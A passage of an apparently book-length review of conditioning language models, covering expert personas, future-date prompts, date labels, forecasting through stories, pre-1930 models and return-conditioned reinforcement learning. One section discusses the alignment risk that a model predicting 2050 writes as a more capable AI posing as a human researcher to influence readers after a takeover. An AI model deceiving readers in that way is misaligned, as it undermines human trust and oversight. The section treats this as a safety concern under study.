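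*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and describes the effects of expert personas on benchmark accuracy as small and hard to predict. The work it cites includes *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy* (Basil and colleagues, 2025). Its own experiment used newer models and real users' requests, such as one for a cardiologist's guideline for treating heart failure, and ran each request with and without the expert role. The table gives the role's effect in percentage points of each scale.

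| Model | Expert depth | Obeying explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |

Qwen3.5-397B scored the depth of all the answers, including its own, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of human readers. The average gain in depth remained when Ji and colleagues left out Qwen's own answers, and the gain also remained after a correction for longer answers. A program checked whether the answers followed instructions on matters such as length and forbidden words. It is unclear whether the answers were also more accurate, because the effect on accuracy changed sign when a different model judged the answers.

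### Why a label lowers performance more easily than it raises it

*PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 personas on 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B solved 67.5% of them with a "dumb" persona and between 70.8% and 72.6% with each of the other 15. It solved 71.8% as a mathematics expert, slightly fewer than the 72.6% it solved as a carpenter.

A likely reason for this asymmetry is that post-training has already brought the assistant close to its best. A model that only continues text has to infer from the prompt how good the author is, and Codex without examples did not default to a good one. Companies train assistants to give correct and helpful answers whatever the prompt implies about the author, so adding "expert" to the prompt changes little. Adding "dumb" can still make the answers worse, because post-training has also taught the model to comply with such requests.

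The mathematics of post-training shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model with a certain persona solves a problem with probability μ, and that further training rewards it with 1 for each correct answer. Under the KL penalty from the previous section, the ideal result multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). The new probability of success is

e^(1/β) × μ / (e^(1/β) × μ + 1 − μ).

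Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time by default, 80% when labelled an expert and 5% when labelled incompetent. If training multiplies the odds of success by 20 in each case, these rates rise to about 95%, 99% and 51%. The expert label then adds less than four percentage points to the default rate, down from 30, while the incompetent label still lowers it by 44, compared with 45 before training.

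Oh and colleagues derive this formula for a model trained with all the personas it will later be given. Training without personas gives weaker protection against a bad one. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, they trained one version on school mathematics in the usual way and another with a random persona before each problem. On the harder set of 500 problems, the worst persona's score rose from 28.6% to 34.0% with ordinary training and to 41.0% with mixed personas. The best persona's score rose less, from 46.0% to 49.6% with ordinary training and to 48.6% with mixed personas. The protection does not always carry over to a new field. On easy programming problems, ordinary training in mathematics slightly widened the relative gap between the best and worst personas.

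A model that resists bad labels may also respond less to labels in general. When Oh and colleagues asked for a kindergartener's solutions, a judging model rated Llama-3.1-8B's solutions more childlike than those of the much larger Qwen3-32B in 50% of comparisons, and less childlike in 33%. Unlike Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B had been trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

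Hu and colleagues offer another explanation for the losses. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts. In support, they report that accuracy dropped more in models with more training in following system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant.

In some of these cases, the persona may have disrupted the form of the model's answers rather than reduced its knowledge. With matching expert personas, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, and lost knowledge alone should not push a model below that.

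### Style or knowledge

A simpler account is that a persona changes an assistant's writing but not its knowledge. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for this. The study put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had another model score the answers from one to five. A general expert persona raised depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More carefully chosen experts raised depth further, to 3.92, but lowered clarity to 4.55 and accuracy to 4.01.

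However, style can affect accuracy when a model does its reasoning in writing. A persona that answers in one short sentence cannot work through a calculation on the page. In Oh and colleagues' analysis, a persona affects only the style of reasoning, and each style has its own success rate. The "dumb" persona could therefore do worse even if the model's knowledge is unchanged.

An expert style can also bring out knowledge that the model would otherwise leave unused. Ji and colleagues give the example of a request for code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The ordinary answer described a generic prediction method, but when the request included "as a data scientist", the answer also included a warning that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can cause dangerous swelling in an injured brain. This is only one example that they chose, and they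 also found that personas encourage unsupported statistics and references, largely because the answers become more elaborate.

Two other results fit poorly with both author inference and the style account. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Higher levels of education, which should matter if the model is matching an author's competence, had inconsistent effects. Hu and colleagues found that models trained on another model's worked reasoning improved in some subjects with almost any persona. One of them scored 5.35 out of 10 on reasoning tasks without a persona, 6.24 on average across all twelve personas and 6.35 with the matching expert, so nearly all of the gain came from having some persona in the prompt.

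A persona can also describe the reader. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested prompts in which the person asking a factual question introduced themselves. On a set of biomedical questions, an introduction unrelated to the subject reduced some models' accuracy by up to 55% of its original level, while a relevant one improved almost all the models. If a model adjusts its answer to the reader's apparent expertise, then "I am a specialist" may have some of the same effect as "you are a specialist".

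Most of these benchmarks are too easy to show whether an expert label could help enough with the unwritten proof. A model that already succeeds 71.6% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.4, or about half a bit, even with a perfect label. Oh and colleagues also tested personas on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which leaves more room for improvement. Llama-3.3-70B solved between 20% and 28% of its problems, depending on the persona. A "clever" persona scored highest, while the mathematics expert solved 24% and the carpenter 23%. Repeated runs with the same persona often varied by several points. Even if the whole difference between the best and worst personas is real, it is again only a factor of 1.4, far less than the factor of hundreds of billions that conditioning on a mathematician would have to provide for the unwritten proof.

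## Conditioning on a future date

Attributing a text to an expert doesn't help with a conjecture that no living expert can prove, so some proposals give the text a future date instead. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model what will be on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in 2050. If the model predicts well, its user can read in an afternoon what researchers would otherwise take decades to write. A mathematician could similarly prompt the model with a journal page dated 2050.

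### What the model has to do

To answer by actually predicting, the model has to work out a plausible course of events from the end of its training data to 2050, including which questions stay open, which methods catch on, who joins the field and whether the forum still exists. It then has to work out the research done in between, because a paper from 2050 builds on results from the 2040s, which build on results from the 2030s. Finally, it has to write one document as authors in 2050 would, leaving out whatever their readers already know.

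The future that the model imagines has to be plausible, not accurate. If it imagines the wrong winner of the 2044 US election, its post about alignment may be just as useful. But any proof in the post has to be correct whichever future the model imagines. The model has to do the mathematics that the field would have done, without the field's seminars, referees and years of failed attempts. Conditioning on a future date does not do this work, just as telling a model that a number is the product of two primes does not factor it.

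### What a typical paper from 2050 contains

Even a perfect predictor could easily return a paper without the proof. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone proves the conjecture by 2050. If someone does, suppose that one in 500 of that year's papers on the subject contains a full proof, while the others cite, apply or generalize it. A random paper on the subject then has a 0.12% chance of containing a proof, and the mathematician needs about 577 samples for an even chance of seeing one. That is far fewer than 693 billion, but a typical sample still won't contain the proof.

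A later date does not always help. It raises the chance that someone has found a proof, but it also gives researchers more time to start taking the proof for granted. If the proof appears in 2034, papers from 2034 and 2035 may discuss it in detail, while a paper from 2050 may mention it only in a footnote. Similarly, a typical Alignment Forum post in 2050 might be a reply in a minor dispute that no reader today could follow.

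The mathematician could ask for the paper that first proved the conjecture. But that condition specifies success as well as a date, and the claim of success may contribute more than the date does.

### Predicting the future or imagining the present

All of this assumes that the model tries to predict what people will write in the future. It could instead predict a page that someone writes today and dates 2050, such as a short story, a parody or a think tank's scenario. That author would have only present-day knowledge, so the date would not help the mathematician.

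Hubinger and colleagues call this alternative simulating a "counterfactual present", a version of today in which the page exists. It need not involve fiction. For example, a model given a full solution to the alignment problem might infer that alignment research is further along than people thought, and reading about such a present could be useful. But the less likely the solution is today, the stranger its explanation may be, such as a hostile AI having written it. Developers could make the condition less surprising by removing information that contradicts it from the training data, as long as the model does not just learn to predict their filtering.

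It is unclear whether a model should assign more probability to someone having already solved the problem or to a document from 2050 having entered its training data. No document in that data came from the future, which may favor the first explanation. However, the data contain documents from many years, and developers sometimes fine-tune a model trained on one year's text on the next year's. A good predictor should therefore be uncertain about when its data collection stopped. That uncertainty makes a document from next year plausible, but it raises the probability of one from 2050 much less.

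Hubinger and colleagues looked for evidence in the models of the time. They showed text-davinci-002, another of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 even though it had accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date. However, the effect did not grow steadily with the date, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when it was dated 2100. It also missed obvious clues, accepting an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections when it was dated to years without midterms, and one about snow in New York dated July.

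GPT-3.5 also tended to use "today" to mean the actual present, even when explicitly told to write from a future date. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that it treats text about the future as fiction. They originally included an example with a future date where the paper now has the ARC label, but removed it because further tests convinced them the effect "wasn't clearly real".

The paper is from January 2023, and the models tested in it are several generations old. Whether a model classifies an article as authentic is also only indirect evidence of what the model would write when given the same date. Hubinger and colleagues say direct evidence is hard to get without good tools for examining a model's internals.

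*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) offers a more precise measurement, although it also covers mostly older models. It infers the year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses the model associates with different years. Across 13 models, this implied year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data, so models seem to have a default present close to their training cutoff. A heading dated 2050 has to override that default, and the measurement does not show whether it can.

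### Time-ordered training

Hubinger and colleagues think that developers could probably train models to predict the future, even if models don't by default. They first suggest presenting the training text in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text written later than the text it has already been trained on. A request for tomorrow's news would then resemble the model's training tasks.

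A request for text from 2050 requires the model to predict years ahead. If the model sees every document in order during training, nearly all its practice is in predicting the very near future. Developers could create longer jumps by withholding the years in between, but a century of text has room for only four separate jumps of 25 years. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they think people could probably extend a model that reliably predicts one minute ahead to much longer periods.

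Researchers have since built series of models with successive cutoff dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces a Polish model of this kind, surveys several earlier series. One of them, ChronoGPT, has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. Its developers wanted to test forecasts on past events whose outcomes were not in the model's training data. Such a series can show how quickly predictions get worse with time after the cutoff, but training 26 versions does not teach any of them to predict 24 years ahead.

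### Date and source labels

The second suggestion is to label every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then give the model the label of an Alignment Forum post from 2050, instead of mentioning the year in the text, where it could also appear in a novel. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting the labels at random points in each document, so that a user could also give the model an unlabelled text and have it fill in the date and source.

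The labels help only if the model treats them as reliable. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep them as accurate as possible and make this policy obvious to the model. Users could still supply false labels later, because the model should have learned only how labels are used during training. But a model that has seen wrong labels may treat a date of 2050 as another mistake.

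Accurate date labels are hard to guarantee. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that digitized print can carry the wrong date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model meant to be trained only on text from before 1931. They filtered the text for anachronisms, but the model still learned some details about World War II, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such details can get in through modern documents with wrong dates or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

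Even a correct label may have little influence on what the model writes. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) pointed out that many facts expire, such as who is president, while most models learn from text collected at one time. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) trained an existing model further on American English from 1990 to 2019, with a label for the year at the start of each passage. The resulting model, TLM-1, fills in missing words and dates. It named the exact year 70% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing among the 30 years. Yet in the sentence "President [blank] made a speech today", it filled the blank with "Obama" for every year.

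They explain this with Bayes' rule. For a missing word w, a context c and a year t,

P(w | c, t) = P(w | c) × P(t | w, c) / P(t | c).

The first factor is the word's probability without the date, and it can outweigh the date's effect if it strongly favors one word. Suppose that, without the year, the model gives Obama 50 times the probability of Clinton in this sentence, and a label of 1995 favors Clinton by a factor of 20. Obama is still 2.5 times as likely as Clinton. When Duderstadt and Helm replaced the first factor with equal probabilities for the four most likely names, the model recovered each president's term.

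This correction would not work for the unwritten proof, because it requires a short list of candidate answers and nobody can list the candidate proofs. TLM-1 also has no label for 2050, because each of its labels stands for a year in its data. The model's internal representations of the labels lie along a curve in chronological order, so someone could try to extend the curve past 2019. But the extended curve would have to predict new ideas as well as gradual changes in vocabulary, which is much harder than predicting the vocabulary changes alone.

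### Forecasts told as stories

The effect of a future date, if there is one, is easiest to see in questions whose answers are now known. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) used the 2022 Academy Awards, held six months after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 officially ended. In one prompt, they listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. In the other, they asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times in the spring of 2023.

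With GPT-4, the story raised the share of correct answers from 19% to 97% for Best Actor, from 25% to 100% for Best Supporting Actor and from 35% to 99% for Best Supporting Actress. The improvement was smaller for Best Actress, from 13% to 42%, and for Best Picture, from 2% to 18%. GPT-3.5 was less reliable. For Best Supporting Actor, its stories gave the award to J. K. Simmons 83 times and to Troy Kotsur, the real winner, only twice.

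Much of the gain for Best Actor came from getting GPT-4 to name one person. When asked directly, it made no prediction almost half the time and named several people another 26% of the time. When it named one person, it was right in 19 of 26 cases, or about 73%. With the story, it was right every time it named one person. Leaving out refusals and multiple answers reduces the gain from fivefold to about a third. For Best Actress, the same adjustment raises the direct result only to about 22%, close to guessing among five nominees, so the story seems to have helped there in some other way.

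The results also cover only five awards. Running a prompt 100 times measures how consistently the model makes a guess, not how often its guesses about different events are right. A well-calibrated forecaster in September 2021 would hardly have been certain that Kotsur would win. Training data from after the official cutoff could explain the model's confidence, but Pham and Cunningham found no sign of such data, since neither model correctly answered any of their questions about basketball results, lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022.

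Both models refused direct requests for monthly inflation figures. GPT-4 did poorly when the story's speaker was an unnamed economist, and better when it was Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, speaking in October 2022. But Powell's figures were closer to what consumers had expected in a survey than to actual inflation. Mentioning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which should have helped, made them less accurate. The figures look more like a present-day author's guess at what Powell might say than a prediction of the economy.

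In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) ran a larger test with 12 newer models and questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions were on average 38 days from being settled. Each model received two prompts with the same news summaries. The direct prompt told the model that it was an excellent forecaster. The other asked for a script, set on the day the question is settled, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

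| Model | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 |

The story clearly made o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet less accurate. The differences for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B are small enough to be chance. Together with the refusals in the Academy Awards experiment, these results suggest that a future setting helps mainly when a model would otherwise not give a forecast. A model that forecasts when asked directly does at least as well without the story, and may lose accuracy with it because it is writing dialogue instead of weighing the evidence.

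Lu also had to tell the models emphatically that the two forecasters are never wrong. Otherwise, the models sometimes wrote a script in which the forecasters regretted a bad prediction. Such a scene is realistic, so a plausible document from the right date can easily omit what the user wants.

*Time-R1* (2025) comes closer to the 2050 prompt, because it trains a model to write text about the future as well as to date news articles and predict events. In one example, the model dated an article about child care to April 2020 by connecting it with the coronavirus pandemic, and was off by a month. The paper describes the model's text about the future as plausible, but plausibility is the easy part of writing a research paper.

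### Models that know nothing after a cutoff

Models trained only on old text allow a more direct test, because people already know what happened in the decades that followed. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. 张 (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.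 But it mostly failed. It wrote about physics in the language of the period without connecting the phenomena.

Hla also had the benefit of hindsight, which nobody asking about 2050 will have. The photoelectric effect and the elevator are good prompts because physicists now know where they led. Choosing them from all the puzzles of 1900 was part of the discovery, so even a success would have depended partly on a search that physicists had already done.

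Levine and colleagues measured how well their model, talkie, anticipates ordinary history. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English. They calculated how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were under the model. Improbability rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The year 2050 is 24 years away, as far as 1954 was from 1930. The leaked knowledge of World War II, if it had any effect, probably made the model look better at anticipating events than it was.

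When people asked talkie about 2026, it described a world much like that of 1930. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model imagined steamships, railroads and penny novels, and considered a second world war unlikely. A person from 1930 might have answered similarly, so these answers do not show that the model failed to predict. But they do show that the most natural continuation of the present may contain little of what comes next.

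The model did better when it had examples from the later period, which the mathematician cannot provide for 2050. Given a few Python programs, it wrote some correct ones, although the language appeared some 60 years after the model's cutoff. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, it was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

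All these models are small by current standards, and much of their training text comes from poor scans. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. A far stronger model with an old cutoff might do much better. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) use a set of 2,344 historical events to test such models' historical knowledge and check whether it includes anything from after their cutoff.

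Modern models have the opposite difficulty when asked to write from the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting made the leading models of the time write convincingly as people from an earlier period. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge stopped earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared models on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text were best at recognizing likely answers, and commercial models were better at writing their own, but no model was fully persuasive.

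A past date is easier for a model to imitate than a future one, because the model was trained on many real documents from the period. If its writing under a past date still reflects the period it writes from by default, its writing under a future date probably will too. The comparison is imperfect, since imitating 1900 requires suppressing knowledge and imitating 2050 requires creating it, but neither difficulty gives much reason to rely on a date in a prompt.

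### The window between too little and too much

Even if developers fix all this and the model really does predict 2050, the request is useful only within a window, according to an argument familiar in AI alignment since 2022. The model has to generalize far enough from its data to produce ideas that nobody has had yet. If a researcher were going to spend the next 24 years repeating the same few points, the model could easily predict their 2050 posts, but nobody would need to read them.

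However, a model that generalizes too well may predict that AI has taken over by 2050. The most accurate continuation of a post dated 2050 under a human researcher's name would then be text by a far more capable AI using that name, perhaps to influence readers. Nobody knows how wide the range is between generalizing too little to produce excellent work and generalizing too well, or whether there is such a range.

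The argument supports choosing a near date. A post from next year requires less generalization from the model than one from 2050, and it leaves less time for a takeover before the post is written. Readers can also check it for warnings before requesting a post from a later date. But it probably contains only a year's progress, so a near date works best if the field is already close to a solution. It is enough for the unwritten proof, for example, if specialists are about to find the proof anyway.

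One suggestion for avoiding future dates is to have the model predict the same day of a researcher's work repeatedly, with the researcher starting each round with written notes from all the previous ones. This can simulate the equivalent of decades of research without changing the date. A takeover on that one day is still possible, but much less likely than one at some point before 2050. The real researcher can also be consulted from time to time to check that the predictions have not drifted. However, everything important has to be written down for the next round, and the notes soon describe a situation no real researcher has ever been in.

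The window may have narrowed since 2022, because AI systems now do original research. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the result real conceptual progress. An accurate prediction of mathematics papers from 2028 would therefore include some with AI authors, even without an AI takeover. A mathematician who wants to settle a conjecture could also simply ask a current model to work on it.

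## Conditioning on success

A page dated 2050 may contain no proof even if someone has found one by then, so a more direct approach is to condition on success. The mathematician's journal heading does this by including a note that referees found the argument correct. Researchers have studied such conditions most closely in games and robot control, where a program can score every attempt.

### Learning from scored attempts

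Suppose a developer has recordings of people of mixed ability playing a video game. At each moment, a recording shows the state of the game, the player's action and any points earned. The developer works out how many points the player went on to earn from each moment, a total researchers call the return. A neural network then learns to predict the action from the state and the return. To make the network play well, the developer gives it the opening state and a high return, say 500. If the first action earns 20 points, the developer asks for 480 next, and so on until the game ends.

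The network learns which actions players took in games that went on to earn a given score, which is not the same as learning which actions are best. If the players choose action a in state s with probability β(a | s), Bayes' rule gives the ideal result of conditioning on a return g:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

An action becomes more likely if it leads to the requested score more often than the average action players take in that state. An action that no player takes keeps a probability of zero. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula with several scores at once, so a user can set a target for each.

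*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of this approach. Many reinforcement learning methods predict the return from the action, but this one predicts the action from the return, hence the name. Training starts with random play. In each later round, the algorithm generates new attempts by conditioning the model on a return between the average of the best recent attempts and one standard deviation above it. It adds the new attempts to a memory that keeps only the highest-scoring ones, so the method uses selection as well as conditioning.

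Upside-down reinforcement learning solved a lunar landing task about as well as one standard method and less well than another. It beat both on a game based on *Doom*, but learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than its rivals. When Srivastava and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of each attempt, the rival methods became unstable, slowed greatly or failed completely, while upside-down reinforcement learning kept much of its performance. In the landing task, requested and obtained returns had a correlation of about 0.98, so the trained agent was responding to the request and not just playing as well as it could. Plain networks were very hard to train reliably, and the researchers had to choose designs that made the request difficult to ignore.

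### Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a fixed set of recordings, with no further practice. Its model has the same architecture as the GPT language models and takes each attempt as a sequence of returns, states and actions. The requested return then works much like a prompt. The table shows the paper's results on four Atari games, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. CQL is a standard method that estimates how valuable each action is.

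| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitating all the data | Imitating the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The last column is the most informative comparison because it shows plain selection, which discards the worst 90% of the data and imitates the rest. Selection did badly on these games, for which Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available recordings. Decision Transformer could also learn how the games work from the poor attempts. On simulated robots, where data were plentiful, this advantage disappeared, with Decision Transformer averaging 56.1 and imitation of the best 10% averaging 56.7.

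The two methods also performed about equally in a task where the agent has to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, and a model that imitated only the successful attempts reached 95.1%. Conditioning on an event with a probability of 3.1% can make it at most 32 times as likely, and here it made success about 31 times as likely, but it relied on roughly 300 successes that were already in the data.

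The conditioning seems to matter more than the transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the small, simple network in *RvS* (2021) matched Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

### The luck problem

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always scores 1 and a gamble that scores 10 one time in ten and −5 otherwise. The gamble's average score is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. In the recordings, players chose each action half the time. Every recording with a score of 10 shows a gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles and averages −3.5, which is worse than the players' average of −1.25. More data would not help, because the model has correctly learned what players did before they scored 10.

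A more modest request works better in this case. If the user asks for a score of exactly 1, the model always takes the safe action. If the user asks for any positive score, the model gambles one time in 11, because the recordings with positive scores contain ten safe actions for every gamble. Its average score is then 0.59.

However, a modest request can fail too. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always pays 1, while one gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the recordings that score 1 come from that gamble. A model asked for 1 therefore picks the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17, although the safe action would have paid 1 every time.

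Conditioning on the outcome changes the apparent odds of the gamble as well as the players' choices. Among recordings that end with a score of 10, the gamble always wins. The model can copy the choice to gamble, but it can't control whether the gamble wins. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably reach a requested outcome only if conditioning on that outcome leaves the odds of the environment's random responses unchanged.

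Their remedy, ESPER, groups the attempts so that knowing an attempt's group does not help predict those random responses. It then labels every attempt with its group's average return. In the first example, ESPER would label each gamble −3.5, even if it returned 10, and each safe action 1. Requesting the highest label would then select the safe action.

ESPER scored a perfect 1.0 on Paster and colleagues' gambling task, while Decision Transformer scored −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game *2048*, ESPER won 81% of the time, compared with 70% for CQL and 57% for Decision Transformer. ESPER also did best at Connect Four, scoring 0.99 out of 1, though the paper gives Decision Transformer's score as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another. However, ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves and estimate average returns, whereas much of Decision Transformer's appeal was that it needed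 no estimates of value.

### When a high request works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out sufficient conditions. The requested return must occur in the data with some probability α from every starting state. The environment must be almost deterministic, departing from its usual response to an action with a probability of at most ε. The request must also fall by the amount of each reward received. If a task has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, then

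requested return − average return obtained ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

Suppose a task has ten steps and 1% of the recordings reach the requested return. If the environment departs from its usual response once in 100,000 steps, the average return falls short of the request by at most about 0.1. If it does so once in 1,000 steps, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. Keeping the bound small for a rarer return requires a more predictable environment.

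Even when the bound is small, the user has to know what return to request, because asking for a mediocre return produces a mediocre agent. In some cases no request works well. Suppose players choose between two actions. They take the first 1% of the time, and it succeeds 99% of the time. They take the second 99% of the time, and it succeeds 1% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so a model conditioned on success takes each action half the time. This raises the success rate from about 2% to 50%, which is a large gain but only about half of what always taking the first action would achieve.

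Brandfonbrener and colleagues found two further problems that occur even without randomness in the environment. One is that complete successes may be extremely rare even when every step toward them is common. In one of their examples, the number of recordings needed for a task of H steps grows as 10 to the power H/2, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately avoid this problem because they need examples of the individual steps, not of whole successes.

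The other problem is stitching, or combining parts of different recordings. Suppose some recordings show travellers who get from home to the station and then take the wrong train, and others show travellers who start at the station and take the right one. A person could combine the two, but no recording that starts at home ends well, so a model asked for success from home has no example to imitate. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where doing well required stitching, methods that estimate the value of each step did far better than return conditioning. Return conditioning did well when the recordings came from people who were already fairly good at the task. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists data coverage, the choice of target return and stitching among Decision Transformer's limitations.

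### Success conditioning in 2026

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that exact conditioning on success cannot lower the success rate, so the luck problem does not show that the method is dangerous in general. The gambler's mistake was to define success as a score of 10 when the goal was a high average score. The paper avoids this by rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 and treating each one as the probability of labelling that attempt a success.

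In the gambling example, a loss of 5 becomes 0, the safe payment of 1 becomes 0.4 and the prize of 10 becomes 1. A safe action then counts as a success 40% of the time and a gamble only 10% of the time. A model that imitates the successes takes the safe action 80% of the time and averages 0.1. This is better than the players' average of −1.25 but well below the 1 it would get by always taking the safe action.

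The method is conservative, and it barely improves the success rate when actions are about equally likely to succeed. The paper gives the example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the data contain both equally often, conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

A stricter definition of success can speed up improvement. In another of the paper's examples, 99 actions have unpredictable scores that average 0.5, and one reliably scores about 0.9. The reliable action exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, compared with about 30% for a typical unpredictable one, so selecting attempts above 0.8 strongly favours it. But it exceeds 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for a typical unpredictable one, so selecting attempts above 0.99 again favours actions that got lucky.

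Repeating the procedure also speeds up improvement, and over many rounds conditioning on success goes from a cautious adjustment to ordinary optimization. If the model in the gambling example generates new attempts and trains on the successes, the odds of the safe action quadruple in each round, and after three rounds the model chooses it 98.5% of the time. The paper shows that if the model collects fresh attempts after every small update, the procedure differs from REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, only in the size of the steps.

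Developers of language models now use the method widely. DeepSeek, for example, used it to stabilize the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model R1. When a model writes a token, chance doesn't affect what happens next, because the token is just added to the text. If success depends only on the finished text, a model that perfectly imitated the successful texts would always succeed. According to a bound in the paper, a model whose prediction error exceeds the minimum by 0.02 nats per text would still succeed at least 90% of the time.

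Luck becomes a problem again when success depends on something outside the text. A collection of forecasts that came true will include many reckless ones. Later events don't affect whether a mathematical proof is correct, so conditioning on a correct proof does not select for this kind of luck, although the mathematician still has no proof to imitate.

### Requests beyond the data

If nobody in the data has reached a score, its probability is zero and conditioning on it is undefined. A neural network still produces an output, because the requested score is only a number and the network can extend the pattern it has learned between scores and actions. Chen and colleagues report that Decision Transformer could sometimes extrapolate in this way. On Seaquest, they could prompt it with returns higher than any in its data. Upside-down reinforcement learning also requests scores slightly beyond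 its past results, but it then acts on those requests and learns from the results.

A new molecule or machine design is useful mainly if it beats the existing ones, so designers have a strong reason to go beyond their data. In *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023) trained DDOM, a diffusion model, on designs labelled with their measured scores. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. At each step, DDOM makes one prediction with the requested score and one without it, then triples the difference between them. This exaggeration, known as guidance, pushes the designs further from typical ones.

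The table compares the best design in the training data with the best of 256 that DDOM generated. A score of 1 matches the best design in a larger set that the model never saw.

| Task | Best training example | DDOM |
|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, shorter sequences | 0.439 | 0.971 |
| DNA binding, longer sequences | 0.467 | 0.688 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.560 |
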